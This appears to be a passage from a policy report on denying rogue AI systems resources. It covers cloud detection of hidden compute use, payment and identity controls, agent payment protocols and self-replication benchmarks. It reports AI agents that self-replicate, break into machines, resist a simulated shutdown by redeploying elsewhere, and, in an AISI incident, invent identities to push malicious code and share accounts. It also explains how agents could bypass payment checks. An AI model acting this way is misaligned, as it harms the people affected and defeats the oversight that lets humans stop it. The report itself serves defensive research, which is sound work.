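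In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) tested six common methods on records of other network attacks because they knew of no public dataset of covert mining in the cloud. On traffic from internet-connected devices, five of the methods were about 96% accurate, but 57% of their alarms were false. Only 2.8% of the test records were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 97.2% accurate. The sixth method raised few false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

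Chakravorty and Elsayed also show that a test can easily exaggerate a detector's ability. When they left timestamps in the data, one method reached 99.996% accuracy, because the attacks had happened in blocks of time and the method could learn when they occurred. On a second dataset, accuracy was above 99.5% when the test contained familiar kinds of attack but fell to between 77% and 80% when it included new ones. A cloud company looking for its first rogue AI would likewise have no confirmed examples to learn from.

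A second check can remove most false alarms if the target responds in a distinctive way. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 28,074 encrypted data streams captured on a campus network, 150 of which came from mining. The miners didn't disguise their traffic beyond encrypting it. At its most sensitive setting, the paper's classifier found 132 of the mining streams but also wrongly flagged 3.85% of the rest, or about 1,075 streams, so only about one alarm in nine was correct. The system then contacted each suspicious address as a miner would. Mining pools, which coordinate miners' work, usually reply in a standard format, and checking for such replies eliminated every false alarm.

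No one has an equivalent test for rogue AI. A miner has to report to a pool to get paid, but a rogue AI could deal with ordinary websites and customers, who would give ordinary replies.

### Why most alarms would be false

Rogue accounts would probably be much rarer than the attacks in these datasets. As an invented example, suppose 10 of a cloud company's 100,000 accounts belong to rogue AIs. A detector that catches 90% of rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 11,000.

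Requiring two detectors to flag an account helps a lot if their mistakes are unrelated. If a second detector with the same error rates checks the flagged accounts, an average of 8.1 rogue accounts and about 10 honest ones remain flagged. But the mistakes may well be related. For example, a company that automates everything could look suspicious in both its login history and its network traffic. If the second detector also flags 20% of the honest accounts that the first wrongly flagged, 200 honest accounts remain.

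The company could also limit its checks to large rentals. Suppose 2,000 accounts rent eight or more GPUs, and 8 of the 10 rogue accounts are among them. One detector would then find 7.2 rogue accounts on average and wrongly flag about 20 honest ones. This advantage shrinks if the rogue AIs switch to smaller rentals.

| Method | Rogue accounts flagged, out of 10 | Honest accounts flagged | Correct alarms |
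|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all accounts | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two detectors with unrelated mistakes | 8.1 | about 10 | 45% |
| Two detectors with related mistakes | 8.1 | about 200 | 4% |
| One detector, large rentals only | 7.2 | about 20 | 27% |
| The same, with only 2 rogue accounts left among large rentals | 1.8 | about 20 | 8% |

False alarms also give rogue copies more time. If investigators clear 20 alarms a day in random order, they need about 50 days to get through 1,009 alarms, and they reach the average rogue account after 25. In the earlier replication-threshold example, a copy needed 20 days to pay for a successor, so the backlog alone would let the population grow. With 18 alarms, investigators would finish in a day. Suspending all 1,009 flagged accounts immediately would avoid the delay, but it would cut off about 1,000 honest customers to stop nine rogue ones.

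The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector runs. The GPU studies classify recordings as short as five seconds, and even a detector that ran only every 30 seconds would make 2,880 checks a day. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, every GPU used by an honest customer would set off about 29 false alarms a day. A provider can reduce random errors by combining readings over hours or days, but that doesn't help when an honest customer's normal work resembles the target.

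### Rentals split between companies

If a rogue AI split its rental of the 160-GPU cluster among twenty companies, each company would see only a small customer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that a provider might notice a split training run from how much data the rented machines exchange with outside addresses, but says this would probably be difficult unless providers share information.

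A rogue AI that split one large model between companies would produce a strong signal. In the earlier serving estimate, each machine sends the next one about half a gigabyte a second, or roughly 42 terabytes a day. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, that would cost about $2,100 a day, more than five times the machine's rent. Separate copies of a smaller model would be harder to spot, because each could run within one company and would have little need to contact the others.

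Sharing alerts lets one company's discovery expose accounts at other companies. Suppose a rogue AI has one account with each of ten companies, and each company has a 20% chance of detecting the account it hosts. Without sharing, the companies find two accounts on average. If all ten accounts use the same payment card and the companies share the details of confirmed cases, there is an 89% chance that at least one company detects its account and the rest can then be found. This assumes that each company's chance of detection is independent of the others'. If the rogue AI used a separate identity and payment card for every account, the companies would still find only two on average.

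If companies share alerts, a false one could also lock an honest customer out of every company at once. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing only cases that an investigator has confirmed, but the delay would give rogue copies more time.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest that cloud companies share customer information through private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. A company would learn that a customer close to a reporting threshold was also renting heavily elsewhere, but nothing about its rivals' other customers. They also recommend that the US government collect figures from cloud companies every six months on the compute they rent to each region. Those figures might show a surge in small rentals from one country, but a few rogue accounts would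 not be noticeable in the totals.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a more sceptical view from the researcher Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all distributed computing. This is a strong objection to any plan to find every rogue copy. It matters less if the aim is to push the population of rogue copies below the replication threshold, provided that copies can't move to companies that don't share alerts.

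### Confidential computing

Some cloud companies offer confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a customer's code and data while a program runs, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. This rules out some checks that would otherwise be possible with the right permission, such as searching a suspect machine's memory for a stolen model's weights. It also makes it harder for a provider to add monitoring software like CryptoGuard without the customer's cooperation. The provider can still see the bill, the machine's power draw as measured from outside, and the amount and destination of network traffic.

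Heim and colleagues think the same technology could eventually help providers by letting customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. A cloud company might, for example, require proof that a customer is running a model from an approved list. That could expose a stolen frontier model, but a rogue AI running an unmodified open-weight model from the list would pass.

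## Payment controls and their record against human offenders

A rogue AI that goes unnoticed on a rented machine still has to pay the rent. Suppose it earns $500 by translating manuals for a client on a freelancing website and tries to spend the money on GPU time. If the money moves through the ordinary banking system, the website, a bank, a card network and the cloud company all handle it, and each can refuse the transaction.

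Freelancing websites usually ask for a legal name and tax details before they pay anyone, and many also ask for a photograph of an identity document. The AI then needs a bank account to receive the money, so it faces the know-your-customer checks described earlier. An American bank must also report suspicious payments to the Treasury, and it can hold a payment or close the account.

The AI pays the cloud bill by entering a card number. The cloud company's bank sends the request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, which checks the balance and spending limits and estimates the risk of fraud. The issuer is trying to establish whether the cardholder approved the purchase, not whether a human made it. The network rarely examines individual buyers, but it writes the rules and can expel merchants that break them. The cloud company can refuse prepaid cards,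 or customers who fail its own identity checks.

A person who lets the AI use their identity defeats most of these checks at once, because the website, the bank and the cloud company all verify the same documents.

If the client pays in cryptocurrency, the AI doesn't need a bank. It can sell the coins for dollars at an exchange, which checks identity much as a bank does and can trace where the coins came from. Or it can avoid banks, card networks and exchanges by paying a seller that accepts cryptocurrency directly, such as the Akash network, where owners rent out spare machines. If the money is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar, the issuer can still block the payment, but with other cryptocurrencies only the seller can refuse it.

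### Money that needs no name

A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a secret number and an address calculated from it. Anyone can create one on a laptop in a moment, and whoever knows the secret can sign payments. *A402* (2026), which proposes a payment system for AI agents, points out that ordinary finance assumes customers have a legal identity, which agents may lack, whereas a blockchain ties assets to keys.

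*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that such access creates new kinds of harm. Its main concern is smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when some condition is met. In most cases nobody, including the creator, can alter or delete a contract once it is running. In the paper's main scenario, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the authorities shut down the agent, the contract would keep collecting money from new victims.

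Smart contracts could also help an AI hire people. The contract automatically pays a supplier who meets its conditions, so the supplier doesn't have to trust the customer or know who it is. Marino and Juels note that an honest seller of compute might not realise it was dealing with an AI, and that a bounty could attract takers long after the AI that posted it had gone. By the same logic, a contract could offer a reward for restarting a stored copy, so shutting down every running copy might not end the population.

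Some AI agents already have crypto wallets, though these agents have owners. One called Terminal of Truths promoted a joke token it had been given until its holding was worth over $1 million. Another, Lobstar Wilde, meant to send someone $100 and sent $450,000. A third lost $100,000 after an attacker fed it a command. A bank can often reverse a mistaken transfer, but a blockchain has no central operator that can do this, so a rogue AI that kept its savings there could lose them through its own mistakes or to theft.

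*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for AI agents that nobody can shut down. In the paper's scenarios, either someone deploys an agent to persist by itself, or an agent that was providing a service escapes and copies itself. Either kind might also hold a wallet and social media accounts.

The word "unstoppable" fits the money better than the AI, because a blockchain can't run a large language model, and the model still needs a GPU that someone can switch off. One approach Marino and Juels describe is to run agents on a network of protected machines whose owners can't read or alter the agents. The owners can still unplug the machines, so an agent lasts only as long as it can attract hosts, which probably means paying them. Allen and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved and ask what could reliably detect and shut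 down agents on infrastructure that no single party controls. They also observe that cryptocurrency is not yet widely used for payments, so an AI that could pay only in cryptocurrency would have a limited choice of suppliers.

American law on cryptocurrency mostly regulates the companies that exchange it for ordinary money. Allen and colleagues trace this to 2013, when FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, issued guidance that treated exchanges as money transmitters but not people who only hold and spend coins. An AI can therefore pay another wallet directly without involving a regulated company. In 2019 FinCEN extended its rules to mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where each came from, and prosecutors have since pursued people behind the mixer Tornado Cash. Those cases depend on finding someone who operates the service. If no human directs an agent's transactions,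 it is unclear whom the authorities could charge.

### Freezes and the public ledger

Agents that pay in cryptocurrency mostly use stablecoins, because a price in bitcoin can change sharply between the order and the payment. This gives defenders a way to block payments. Circle and Tether, which issue the two best-known dollar stablecoins, can freeze tokens and have done so at the request of sanctions authorities, according to Allen and colleagues. The issuer adds an address to a list in the token's contract, and the contract rejects any transfer from that address.

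A stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet without knowing who owns it, so a freeze works as well against software as against a person. But someone first has to link the address to wrongdoing, and the money may move before the issuer acts. A rogue AI could also save in bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer, and buy stablecoins only when a bill is due, though it would then bear the risk of price swings. Marino and Juels list other ways around the controls, including mixers, exchanges in countries without regulation, and stablecoins with laxer checks.

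Even a small daily risk of a freeze would matter to an AI that had to save up. In the earlier invented example, a copy clears $20 a day and needs $400 to set up a successor. If copies kept their savings in stablecoins and faced a 2% risk of a freeze each day, about one in three would lose its savings before the twentieth day.

Investigators can also use the public ledger, which records every transfer between addresses. In 2021 the US Justice Department traced a 75-bitcoin ransom paid by Colonial Pipeline and recovered 63.7 of the coins because the FBI had obtained the private key to the wallet that held them. Tracing is less useful without a key or a cooperative company. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said that about 69% of the money was still traceable but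 that companies had frozen only about 4%.

The ledger doesn't show whether a payer is human. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found this when it tried to count payments made through x402, an agent payment protocol described below. An x402 payment looks identical to any other USDC transfer of the same technical type, so the paper had to count all of them and could give only an upper limit.

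Marino and Juels suggest further safeguards, such as spending limits, wallets that need a second signature from a human, and smart contracts with an off switch. An owner can build these into an agent's wallet, but a rogue AI that made its own wallet would leave them out. Another of their proposals avoids this problem by having stablecoin issuers and other platforms that can freeze funds demand proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan, before releasing an unusual payment. Marino and Juels warn that an AI might trick someone into approving.

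### Payment systems built for agents

Card networks have started to register AI agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay on a user's behalf, and the user decides what the agent may buy (Mastercard, 2025). Banks and merchants can tell that an agent made the purchase. In *SoK*, a survey of agent payments, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) consider the system poorly suited to frequent small payments because the network authorises each one separately. Separate authorisation is useful for denying resources to a rogue AI, because it gives the bank a chance to refuse each payment.

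Visa's equivalent is the Trusted Agent Protocol. Visa vets each agent and gives it a digital key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its requests with the key, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants how to check the signature. Merchants can then distinguish approved agents from unknown bots.

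Neither system forces a rogue AI to identify itself. An AI that can operate a web browser can type in a card number as a person would, and then it faces only the usual fraud checks. Merchants could refuse all automated purchases that lack a signature, but they would have to recognise them as automated, and few would want to turn away customers while the systems are so new. In November 2026, Visa was still enlisting merchants and payment companies to test agent payments, with more than 140 participants at the start, according to a company announcement in Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*.

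Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does not vet the agent but has the user sign digital "mandates" that set out what it may buy, from whom and until when. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent pays with a restricted card credential, the bank that issued the card can enforce the limits on merchant, amount and expiry date. On a blockchain, only the token's contract can enforce anything, and it checks only what the wallet signed. A mandate for a card payment can be traced to a cardholder, but one for a cryptocurrency payment may be traceable only to a key, so a rogue AI that held its own key could write and sign its own mandate.

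Coinbase's x402 requires the least human involvement. When an agent requests a paid service, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in the stablecoin USDC, and a company called a facilitator checks it and submits it to the blockchain. *x402 payments*, a guide from Coinbase's blockchain network Base, says that any agent with a funded wallet can pay, with "no pre-existing relationship or account required".

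A facilitator could refuse suspicious purchases of compute. *Hardening x402* (2026) warns, as a privacy problem, that the facilitator receives the web address of the service, a description and a stated reason for each payment, and this information would help it decide which purchases to refuse. However, You and colleagues found that most x402 payments don't depend on a particular facilitator. In 98.7% of the 26,653 completed USDC authorisations they sampled on Base, anyone who held the signed message could have submitted it, and the money would still have gone to the named recipient. So if one facilitator refuses a rogue AI's payment, the seller can take the same signed message to another, or submit it without one.

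You et al. propose a contract that enforces the terms of a payment mandate, including which facilitator may submit the payment. In their tests, the contract rejected all 10,800 altered mandates. It protects an owner whose agent or supplier departs from the agreed terms, but it can't protect the public from an agent that has no owner, because that agent chooses the terms.

Users log in to the agent wallets from Coinbase and Circle with a code sent by email. Coinbase's *authenticate wallet*, a set of instructions for agents, says that an agent with access to email can complete this step itself, and Circle's guide says much the same. Coinbase's wallets let the user limit spending per session and per transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. These limits help careful owners, but an AI that had opened its own email account would have no owner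 to set them. The wallet company might still notice unusual activity and suspend the service.

In November 2026 Visa combined the two approaches. Its experimental wallet, Visa CLI, lets agents earn as well as spend (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). According to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*, an agent can take paid tasks, such as making a video advertisement, once its owner adds a US Visa card to verify it. Visa doesn't accept prepaid or corporate cards for this. The agent earns and pays in a stablecoin through the owner's wallet, so the card serves only as identification. By default the agent must ask its owner before every payment and can't raise its own spending limit.

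Each card can cover up to 25 agents, so the check is a weaker barrier to copying. If a rogue AI paid someone $600 to use a card, as it might for a cloud account, the cost would be $24 per agent.

| System | What ties the agent to a person | Could an agent pay without one? |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registration of the agent, and the user's card | Not as a registered agent; it could still use a stolen card like a human shopper |
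| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Vetting of the agent, which then signs its requests | Yes, if the merchant accepts unsigned requests |
| Google AP2 | A signed mandate | Harder with a card; possible with a wallet the AI controls |
| x402 | Nothing beyond control of a wallet | Yes |
| Coinbase and Circle agent wallets | An email address | Yes, if the AI controls the inbox |
| Visa CLI | The owner's US Visa card | Only by misusing someone's card and approvals |

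Other companies are trying to add identity to agent payments. Skyfire's "Know Your Agent" service, for example, links agents to verified credentials, according to Zhang and colleagues. Much may depend on who bears the losses, because a company that has to cover an agent's losses has a reason to find out who is behind it. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* reported in November 2026 that the industry had yet to settle who pays when an authorised agent makes the wrong transaction.

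### Results against human criminals

Banks have checked customers for decades, but the results are poor by the most common measure, the share of criminal money seized. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had about $1.6 trillion to launder in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1% of what passed through the financial system, probably around 0.2%. In 2016 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities had frozen or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and permanently confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, concluded in 2020 that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances worldwide.

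Nobody can observe total criminal income, so all three rest on rough estimates of it. The UN agency combined earlier studies and estimated that between 2.1% and 4% of world output was available for laundering. But errors of that size would hardly change the conclusion, because if Europol had overestimated criminal income by a factor of two, the share confiscated would still be only about 2%.

Identity checks also vary in quality. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this by posing as consultants and emailing more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. In results published in 2012, firms failed to ask for proper identification in nearly half of their replies, and asked for none at all in 22%. Many countries have tightened their rules since, but the experiment is still unusually relevant to AI because the researchers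 did everything by email under false names.

The record on ransomware is more encouraging. FinCEN reported in 2025 that banks and other financial companies had notified it of $1.1 billion in ransom payments for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. The number of incidents hardly changed, from 1,512 to 1,476. These reports miss payments that no financial company noticed. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, used ledger records instead and found a similar fall, from $1.25 billion to about $814 million. Its totals tend to rise later as it identifies more of the gangs' addresses.

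Payment controls probably deserve only part of the credit. Police disrupted two of the largest gangs, ALPHV and LockBit, between December 2023 and February 2024, and more victims refused to pay. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, said the share of its clients that paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 25% in late 2024, though its clients may not be typical. Better backups would also reduce a rogue AI's income from extortion, without anyone having to identify the AI.

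North Korea's remote workers are the closest human parallel to a rogue AI earning a wage. They use false or stolen identities to get programming jobs at foreign companies, and send much of their pay to the North Korean government, which sanctions exclude from most banking. A UN panel reported in 2024 that they earned $250 million to $600 million a year. That range is one government's estimate with no published method, so it shows the rough scale at best.

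These workers depend on people in the countries where they claim to live. Christina Chapman, an American, kept laptops at her home in Arizona so that overseas workers would appear to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison, but most of the workers remained out of reach. At $2 per GPU-hour, $17 million would rent the 160-GPU cluster from the earlier estimates for about six years.

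### What would carry over to an AI

Seizing 1% of a rogue AI's income would barely slow it, but evading the controls could cost it much more. Suppose a copy takes in $60 a day and spends $40 on running costs, leaving the $20 surplus from the earlier example. If a money launderer charges 10% of all income, the surplus falls to $14, and the copy needs about 29 days instead of 20 to pay for a successor. At 20%, it needs 50 days. A fee of one third would leave no surplus. Competition may also shrink the surplus, so a moderate fee could keep a population below the replication threshold even if the authorities never confiscated anything. Drug traffickers can pay such fees because their profit margins are large, and so could an AI that made its money from fraud.

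A rogue AI also has less choice about how to spend its money than a trafficker, who can buy a house or keep cash for years. The AI has to keep paying for machines, and companies that own large numbers of GPUs can check where a big customer's money comes from.

Payment controls would do more to limit an AI's growth than to prevent its survival. If an AI earned what the UN panel estimates North Korea's workers earn and spent it all on GPUs at $2 an hour, it could rent between 14,000 and 34,000 of them. If these were H100s, they would be roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of the compute operating at the end of 2025. That is plenty for survival but far less than the leading AI companies have. An AI might exceed that range, since the money stolen from Bybit alone would rent about 86,000 GPUs for a year if the thieves could spend it without a seller or exchange stopping them.

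An AI's clearest advantage is in labour. North Korea has to train and supervise each worker, while an AI can start another copy for as long as it has compute. It could run thousands of small accounts, keep every payment below the level that attracts attention, and apply to new banks as fast as old ones closed its accounts. Supplying new names and faces for these accounts would be harder. As forged documents and video improve, banks may have to rely more on in-person checks, and an AI would need to recruit people to attend them.

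Arrest would be much less effective against a rogue AI. Prison removes an offender and may deter others, but the police can only shut down the copies of an AI they find, and it may have more elsewhere. They can still arrest human helpers like Chapman. An AI might deceive its helpers about who employs them, and the threat of prison would then deter them less. But it would have trouble keeping them honest, because a helper who controlled the bank account could take the money, and the AI couldn't go to the police.

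## Controlled tests of replication and resource acquisition

The evidence on payment controls comes from their use against human criminals. Researchers test AI models by giving them tools and an assignment, usually on isolated computers, and counting how often they succeed. Several teams have tested self-replication this way since 2025, but they have learned far more about how well models can copy themselves than about how well models could pay for somewhere to run.

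### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in April 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of storage, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping the copy running. AISI says the tasks include passing know-your-customer checks for financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. Keeping a rogue AI from getting resources through legitimate markets depends on blocking these two steps, but RepliBench only simulates them.

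*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families in the original tests. Grey and Segerie listed identity verification among the weak points the same year.

The scoring was generous because it counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model that scores 50% succeeds in only about 7% of single attempts. Software can retry easily, so ten attempts may be a fair allowance for a technical task such as installing a program. Ten attempts are less fair for an identity check, since a bank that receives nine clumsy forgeries can link them and reject the tenth.

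On 11 of the 20 evaluations, success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The five best models did well at obtaining compute and money but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines.

That pattern looks bad for denial, which tries to stop models at the stage where they performed best. But a simulated identity check may leave out much of what makes a real one hard to pass, such as comparison with official registers or another review when the account's activity changes. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in reality.

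The average also understates the difficulty, because a real rogue AI would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages and could not retry, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

### Copying within supplied machines

Smaller studies have looked at individual steps. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five tasks inside containers, walled-off parts of a computer that behave like separate machines. Each model had to copy its own program, start a second process, leave a process running in the background, schedule a regular restart, and copy its program into a neighbouring container. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task (65%).

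Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and three Claude models passed only two each. Raizada and colleagues do not report refusals, so a model with a low count could have failed at some tasks or declined them. They also seem to have run each task only once per model.

The overall score is harder to interpret than the pass counts. It combines success with speed, stealth and economy, and takes a geometric mean across the tasks, so one bad result lowers it sharply. A model that scored 50 on four tasks and 0.5 on the fifth would get about 20 overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last on this score despite passing every task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with two passes.

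The models copied the agent program, which sends requests to a model and carries out the replies. The containers had 1 gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of a frontier model. A copy like this stops working when the company that provides the model closes the account the copy uses. SOCK's scales for replication and persistence run from 0 to 5. No model scored above 2 on either scale, but none of the tasks tested higher levels.

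SOCK also leaves out buying compute. Raizada and colleagues call this central to the more lasting kinds of persistence, but considered access to money and outside suppliers too complicated to simulate.

In a July 2025 experiment, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory had agents keep an AI service responsive as demand changed. Copying themselves might help the agents do this, but the researchers did not tell them to do it. Larger models within a family tended to copy themselves more, but some highly capable models stayed within their limits. Scarce resources made some models copy themselves less, while the threat of a shutdown could bring the copying back even when the instructions prohibited it.

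In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) then made the shutdown threat persistent. They tested 21 model variants, mostly from 2025 or earlier, on a cluster that the laboratory supplied. Each agent ran as a service and was told to keep that service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down its instances. Starting more instances in the same place helped only briefly. To finish the task, an agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process did not affect.

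Eighteen of the 21 variants started a new instance in some runs, but only seven ever completed the move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed it in 70% of its runs without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. The rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per variant, too few for small differences between models to mean much.

Many agents wasted resources. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three instances in 80% of its runs but completed the move in only 20%. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already set up a stable replacement but unnecessarily created another after detecting that the original service was still shrinking. A rogue AI that behaved like this on rented machines would run up a conspicuous bill and quickly reach any limit on the size of its account.

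The laboratory had already given these agents a paid-for cluster and permission to start services on it, which are the most important things to withhold under a denial strategy. At least for the proprietary models, the new instances cannot have contained the weights, because those stay with the companies that own them.

### Breaking into another machine

In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested whether a model could take over a machine and run a copy on it. An agent had one machine, and another hosted a website with a single deliberate security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the second machine, and install a model there along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run counted as successful only if the new copy answered requests.

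| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
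| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Three of the four Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest of the Qwen models instead. Their results measure skill at breaking into computers and installing software, which a stolen frontier model would also need, but the model they installed was weaker than they were.

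Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, since a determined person could reword the request or train the refusals out of an open-weight model. But it raises the rates considerably. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of the runs where it didn't refuse, but in only 15% of all its runs. The small Qwen3.6-27B also had a 33% rate with refusals excluded, but the two models may not be equally capable, because with so few runs the true rate for either could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

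Breaking in was usually easier than setting up the copy. Claude Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but produced only six working copies. AISI likewise found that models in 2025 struggled with the later stages of replication. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies, so that weakness may already be disappearing, at least on simple targets.

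Copies could also make further copies. On isolated test machines, copies of the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. The researchers also rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It spread to the other three without help in 2 hours and 41 minutes, when the researchers stopped it. Such a chain is therefore possible, but this test doesn't measure how often it would succeed. If each step had an independent 33% chance, three in a row would work about once in 27 attempts.

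The researchers named the target, gave every machine a suitable GPU and enough storage, and left out the defences a company would normally have. They also arranged for each machine on the international route to lead to the next. The test websites stored login details for the underlying machine in places where real websites rarely do. The models still had to find the flaw and work out how to transfer the weights. In a few runs, the agent downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face without being prompted.

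A copy that steals its machines needs successful break-ins, rather than income, to reach the replication threshold. With a one-in-three chance of success, it needs three attempts on average to replace itself. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so three attempts would take at most about three hours if equally weak machines were always available. The researchers expect the main bottleneck in practice to be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. The supply of such servers depends on how well their owners protect them and how soon they notice an intruder, not on customer checks or payment controls.

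### Identity checks and earning money

None of these tests measures how well live identity or payment checks stop AI agents. To measure that, researchers would have to send agents to real banks, marketplaces and cloud companies, then record how many accounts the agents obtained, what each account cost, and how long it lasted. RepliBench comes closest, but its tasks are simplified, and the averages in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* do not show how models did on identity checks alone.

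The missing figures matter a great deal to denial. Suppose, as an invented example, that each application costs a rogue AI $5 in forged documents and machine time. If one application in 20 succeeds, an account costs $100 on average, a modest addition to the $400 cost of setting up a successor in the earlier example. If one in 200 succeeds, an account costs $1,000, and the same copy would need 70 days to pay for a successor instead of 20. We can't tell which case applies from a benchmark that shows only that a model can sometimes pass a mock check.

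Researchers could adapt the experiment described earlier in which political scientists emailed thousands of company-formation firms under false names. An AI agent could write the emails, and researchers could compare its results with those of human applicants. Opening bank accounts under false names would raise much more serious legal problems, so the banks would have to agree in advance. Their managers could consent without warning the staff who check the applications.

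Two experiments provide a little evidence about whether AI can earn money. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes one in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. This source is second-hand and does not identify who ran the test. In the other experiment, the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

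These results make the strong RepliBench scores for obtaining money look less impressive. A copy that earns nothing can't pay for successors, even if it can easily open accounts. It could still survive on its starting money, since $5,000 would rent a single GPU for about 104 days at $2 an hour. But four days is a short time to build a business, and newer models may do better. Because the experiments tested legitimate trade, they provide little evidence about income from fraud.

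### The July 2026 runs

In July 2026 AISI unintentionally learned how some models behave on the open internet while it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It had run seven models 122 times in total. To measure the models' full ability, it had given them internet access and switched off the filters developers use to prevent misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

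Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The agents were trying to solve the hacking exercise, not to copy themselves or rent machines. Still, the incident shows that an agent can set up false identities online without anyone telling it to. An account on a code-sharing site requires much less proof of identity than a bank account, so the agent did not face anything like a KYC check.

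One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This is more worrying for denial, because copies that shared accounts this way could split the cost of an identity check, as in the earlier example of ten copies to an account.

AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because data was leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff were able to stop every run within an hour, and did, because AISI controlled all the machines. No single operator could switch off a rogue AI spread across several cloud companies.

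AISI warns against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. It is also unclear whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

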